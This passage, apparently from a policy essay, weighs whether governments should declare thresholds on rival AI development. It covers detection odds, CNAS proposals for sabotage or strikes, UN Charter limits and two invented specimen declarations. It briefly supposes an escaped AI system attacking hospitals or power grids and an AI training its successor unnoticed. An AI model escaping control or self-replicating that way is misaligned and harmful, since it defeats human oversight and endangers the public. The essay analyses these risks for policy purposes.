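No text exists yet, but Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of possible standards before the Miami summit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain is also asking other countries to accept limits it has not yet imposed at home, because it has put an international agreement ahead of its own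 AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

### What should exist first

Before a government threatens to respond if a rival crosses a threshold, it should know how it would recognize the crossing. Suppose 2 out of 100 large data centres are running a forbidden project, and intelligence analysts catch 90 per cent of such projects but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of innocent sites. They will flag about 1.8 guilty sites and 4.9 innocent ones, so a flagged site has only a 27 per cent chance of being guilty. If a second source with the same accuracy also flags the site, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, provided the two sources make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes may not be independent if, for example, the sources are a spy and a satellite analyst who have read each other's reports.

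Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the American government to start on this work. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, he assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. He recommends better technical tracking of the inputs to AGI and of the leading systems' performance. He also wants an exercise in which officials would work out at what point and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. At an event the following week, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

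Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators, cyberattack and bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted in Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also wants talks with Beijing that cover AGI. He and his colleague Daniel Remler had already urged Trump to talk to Xi about measures against military AI accidents, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

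Reactions focused on the bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness", and Wilkins mocked the idea. The Chinese portal China.com used the words "utterly reckless" in its headline and told readers that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on China. Stokes held no office and had only asked officials to study an option. If the Pentagon held his exercise publicly, Beijing could easily take it for a threat.

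Officials can rehearse more quietly in crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series run by RAND in which participants face an AI emergency under a simulated national security adviser. Organizers of such an exercise could give participants conflicting evidence of a recursion and record how certain they had to be before they acted.

The government also needs responses it can carry out. Gekker and colleagues suggest that researchers work out which level of response suits each kind of hostile act, and how each rival would perceive that response. Their proposal covers attacks on American AI, but a threat against a rival's project needs the same preparation. If a missile strike turned out to be the only workable option, officials would know not to threaten something milder.

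Legal authority may be the hardest requirement. A 2018 American law lets the president authorize military action in foreign cyberspace against China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only in response to an active campaign of cyberattacks, which does not include training a model. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack. A project that might make its owner dominant in two years is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

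The UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so it affects the declaration as well as the attack. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using it would be. A state could avoid the problem by threatening sanctions instead, or reduce it by not mentioning force.

### Two specimen declarations

Both texts below are invented illustrations. The first is vague and unilateral, and an American president could put it in a national security strategy.

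> The United States will not allow a hostile power to gain a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. It reserves the right to respond to any such attempt by all necessary means.

The president could issue this declaration without consulting anyone abroad, and it would not restrict American companies. "Hostile power" does not name China, which makes the declaration slightly easier for Beijing to ignore. "Decisive strategic advantage" describes a result, so a Chinese company could not tell which training run would cross the threshold. The Security Council used the phrase "all necessary means" to authorize war against Iraq in 1990, and Chinese diplomats would notice that.

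The text also lacks an assurance. Chinese officials who already regard chip controls as containment would probably read the text as a claim to permanent American superiority. It might make them more careful for a while, but it would also give them a reason to hide projects and protect data centres.

The second text is exact and joint.

> The United States and China will each prevent anyone on their territory from starting an AI training run of more than 10²⁷ operations without written approval from a named person. If either government reports an unapproved run to the other, the host government will stop it within 72 hours. If it does not, the other may take proportionate measures against that run. Neither government will interfere with runs that comply.

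Under this declaration, a laboratory knows what to do, and the assurance is explicit. The high limit makes the deadline workable because Colossus 2, at the speeds used earlier, would need about 26 days for a run of that size, which would give the host time to stop it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Colossus 2 could finish in under three days, before the deadline. But the higher limit would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, as well as a recursion made up of many smaller runs.

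The rule would affect American companies first, since Horinger would need almost a year for a run of that size. Checking compliance would require access to the companies' records, because satellite images cannot show whether someone signed a form. The third sentence would be the hardest to negotiate, and both governments might prefer to delete it and state their responses separately.

The joint text would make it less likely that a system starts training its successor unnoticed. Even if both governments obeyed it, though, it would do little about the other main fear, a deliberate bid for dominance. A company could approve a run meant to produce superintelligence and still comply fully. The vague text puts more emphasis on bids for dominance than on unnoticed training.

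### What could prompt a real declaration

NATO's cyber statement came seven years after the attacks on Estonia, and its space statement came 14 years after China's anti-satellite test. A first AI declaration will probably also follow an incident. An escaped AI system could launch a cyberattack on another country's hospitals or power supply, like the attack on Hugging Face but with deaths. A warning from a government's own experts could also lead to a declaration. Such a warning prompted Burnham to act, but not to threaten anyone.

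An attack on AI infrastructure could also prompt a first declaration. A Georgia Tech commentary on Iran's strikes in the Gulf predicts that commercial data centres will remain targets in war. If Washington discovered that a foreign state had been sabotaging American training runs, it would face strong pressure to say how it would respond next time. The first declaration therefore seems more likely to protect a state's own AI than to forbid a rival's. A protective declaration would also fit the law and the cyber precedents much better.

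A state might declare a threshold on a rival's development after intelligence about a secret project or a sudden breakthrough, which is the case Stokes has in mind. The rival would already have started by then, so the state would be attempting compellence.

### The case for never issuing one

A government may decide that no wording of a declaration is safe enough. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that intelligence will wrongly indicate that a rival has crossed the line, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is about 40 per cent. Officials could wait for better evidence if they had made no declaration, but after a public one they would have to explain the delay, possibly to a legislature that had seen the same report.

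There may also be no AI threshold worth declaring. Stokes argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. He also argues that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. If he is right, a government could apply the thresholds it has already declared to particular Chinese weapons or cyberattacks as they appear.

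A government can act while staying silent. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and did not admit it until 2018. Israeli officials believed that if they said nothing, President Assad could avoid retaliating. Assad denied that there had been a reactor and did not strike back. A state that sabotaged an AI project might hope for the same result, though a company that lost a billion-dollar training run might be less willing to keep quiet.

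But a secret policy cannot deter a rival that does not suspect it. If a government would attack over a recursion, its silence could cause a conflict that a warning might have prevented. The Syrian case gives this objection only limited support, because Syria built its reactor even though Prime Minister Menachem Begin had publicly declared, after the Osirak raid in 1981, that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.
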